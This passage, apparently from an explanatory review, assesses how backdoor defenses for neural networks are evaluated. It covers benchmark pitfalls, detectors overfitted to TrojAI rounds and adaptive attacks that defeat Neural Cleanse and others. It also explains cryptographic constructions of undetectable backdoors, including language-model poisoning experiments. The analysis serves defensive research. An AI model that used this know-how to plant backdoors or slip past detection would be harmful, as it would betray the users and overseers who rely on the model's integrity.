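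The effect on *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which isolates samples that the network learns unusually fast, was even larger. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, all 500 samples it isolated were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were when the rate was 5%. A test at 10% alone would have made the method look perfect. Attackers have good reason to choose a low rate, and Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) mention in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that about 100 poisoned examples can be enough to attack a dataset collected from the web.

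The benchmark also helps settle the disagreement over whether networks learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones. They usually did, especially with stronger triggers and more poisoned samples. With BadNets, however, the training loss was not always lower for poisoned samples than for clean ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that random cropping during training sometimes removed the small patch. This would explain why an earlier study that covered only BadNets attacks came to the opposite conclusion.

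The choice of network and settings can also make a defense look better than it is. With 1% of the training data poisoned, triggers such as the WaNet warp and ISSBA's noise generally had a lower attack success rate (ASR) on VGG-19 than on the other networks before any defense, so a low ASR after a defense on VGG-19 is weaker evidence that the defense worked. ANP and NAD, unlike I-BAU, were sensitive to their settings, which a real defender can't tune to an unknown attack.

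### Detectors that fit one set of models

A shared test is less informative if developers adapt their methods to it. Reese and colleagues investigated this by running the detectors submitted to each of three TrojAI image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on models from the other two.

Many detectors did well only on the models from their own round. The December detectors from ARM and UC San Diego did well on December's models but poorly on August's and February's. SRI's February detectors did well on February's models but did not generalize well to earlier ones. The team that included Purdue and Rutgers made the most progress. Its August detectors did poorly on February's models, but some of its February detectors did well on both February's and August's models and fairly well on December's.

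The program's scores stayed steady while teams submitted new detectors for each round. A single unchanged detector would probably have done worse, and a defender facing an unfamiliar model is effectively using one.

Reese and colleagues also checked whether detectors had memorized the models used to develop them. For the February round, they compared scores on the training models given to teams, the hidden test models, and a second hidden set held in reserve. Three early submissions from the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones.

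In the TrojAI examples examined, no team did much better on the test models than on the reserve set. This suggests that teams had not learned about the hidden test models by submitting detectors repeatedly. TrojAI's scores are therefore credible for the kinds of models in each round.

### Attackers who know the defense

An attacker who knows how a defense works can try to violate its assumptions. Cinà and colleagues list three such attacks against backdoor defenses. All three defeated Neural Cleanse, and two defeated Activation Clustering. Spectral Signatures, STRIP, SentiNet and ABS each failed against at least one. Defenses that reconstruct triggers and defenses that separate latent features can therefore both fail against an informed attacker. Cinà and colleagues point out that these attacks tend to break the same defenses. A newer method may have no known weakness only because nobody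 has looked for one.

When designers attacked their own methods, FeatureRE and Beatrix became much less reliable, while CLIBE still found most backdoors. These tests probably understate the risk, because designers have less reason than a real attacker to find the most damaging attack. Abad and colleagues report that researchers almost never test defenses against attackers who know about them.

### When a trigger looks like an ordinary feature

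More testing can't solve every problem, because a trigger may be the same kind of pattern that a network is supposed to learn. Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrate this by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet. The pictures are still correctly labeled, and cats in hats are plausible. But a model trained on them becomes more likely to label other pictures "cat" when someone adds a hat.

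Natural backdoors support the same point. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label the picture "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a defender can't distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this claim with examples rather than a formal impossibility proof. Some triggers can still be easy to find. A yellow square on a stop sign looks suspicious because people know what stop signs normally look like, but that knowledge is itself an assumption about the data.

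They trace existing defenses to several kinds of assumption, each of which an attack can violate. Besides separation in the latent features and a particular form of trigger, they list two others:

- Poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean ones. A clean-label attack can break this rule because its labels are correct.
- The useful features in clean data each appear in more samples than the attacker can poison. This allows some defenses to guarantee protection against a limited number of poisoned samples, but real datasets also contain useful features that are rare.

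They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is any property that a picture either has or lacks, such as containing cat ears or a trigger. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on pictures with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other pictures with it. Performance here means the margin by which the score for the supplied label exceeds the others. The strength of the feature is then

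s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the improvement from one more example. Suppose that going from 20 to 21 pictures with a red square raises the average margin from 1.0 to 1.3, while one more picture with grass raises it from 3.00 to 3.01. The square has a strength of 0.3 and the grass only 0.01. The defense removes the training samples that contain the strongest feature.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the method can identify the poisoned samples if their assumption holds, and report that an efficient approximation works against several standard attacks. Measuring strength directly takes a lot of computation. To illustrate the measurement with a red square on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data.

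The definition doesn't depend on the trigger's form, because "this picture has been warped" is as valid a feature as "this picture contains a square". But the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature may be wrong. The paper's own example of a strong natural feature is a rare dog breed, where one more picture helps a lot. If such a breed is a stronger feature than the trigger, the defense could remove legitimate pictures and leave the poison. The paper argues that the stronger feature would then make a better trigger, so a defense has no reason to remove the attacker's feature instead. This is reasonable as a definition of the problem, but it doesn't help a defender whose attacker has planted the weaker feature. A trigger that the network must compare with each picture's content might also need many examples before it works, which would make it weak by this measure.

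Any claim that a defense works on all triggers needs to be qualified by what the defense assumes about the trigger. FeatureRE, for instance, makes few assumptions about pixels but requires the trigger to produce consistent latent features. DBD requires that the network can't learn the trigger well without labels.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove a limit on backdoor detection. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Detectability depends on the defender's access, so they give separate constructions for defenders who can only query the model and for those who can also inspect its weights.

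The first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The altered classifier treats one part of the input as a message and another as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker determines the output. Otherwise the classifier behaves exactly as before.

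A signature-based trigger is an extreme form of input-specific trigger, because a signature for one message does not work for another. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. This holds even if the defender can read the weights, so trigger reconstruction would fail. But the defender might notice the network's procedure for checking signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide in this version.

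Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any network can be converted into one with the same outputs whose weights don't change under gradient descent, whatever the loss function. The conversion adds only one layer. But a defender who tried to fine-tune the converted network would see that its weights didn't change, which would be suspicious.

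The second construction also protects the backdoor from a defender who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

The values gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training only adjusts the weights wᵢ. The attacker trains the model normally but tampers with the random numbers so that the gᵢ look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to the input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the classification. To detect the tampering, a defender would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

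The trigger here is the same for every input and changes relatively few of the input's values, so it is close to the small fixed pattern that Neural Cleanse was designed to find. The search would still have to fail, because an efficient search that found such patterns in backdoored models but not in clean ones would be a detector. A defender may therefore be unable to find even a simple trigger.

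Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is true for a detector that must work on every classifier, but their strongest result only covers networks with one hidden layer of random features. They have a similar construction for a one-layer network with ReLU units, the most common type of unit in image classifiers. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive if the network's random starting weights then went through ordinary training, as they do in almost all image classifiers. They also write that attacks based on poisoned data would probably be detectable.

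Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on 1,000 labeled examples teaches the model to recognize triggers, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognizes them too. So the attacker could not plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender both succeeded with an easy secret rule and did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

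This excludes tampering with the weights or random numbers, so it doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues. It also doesn't show that a defender can detect or remove a backdoor. Kaneko assumes the defender has representative examples labeled as triggered or clean, but someone who has only a finished model usually has no triggered examples.

A defender may be able to disable an undetectable backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training procedure, including the source of its random numbers, or averaging the model's answers over many noisy copies of each input. They prove that averaging works if the noise is much larger than the trigger's change to the input. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and an opaque patch or a sepia filter can change pixel values by far more than the amount of noise a classifier could tolerate. An attacker who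 knows the noise level can also choose a larger trigger.
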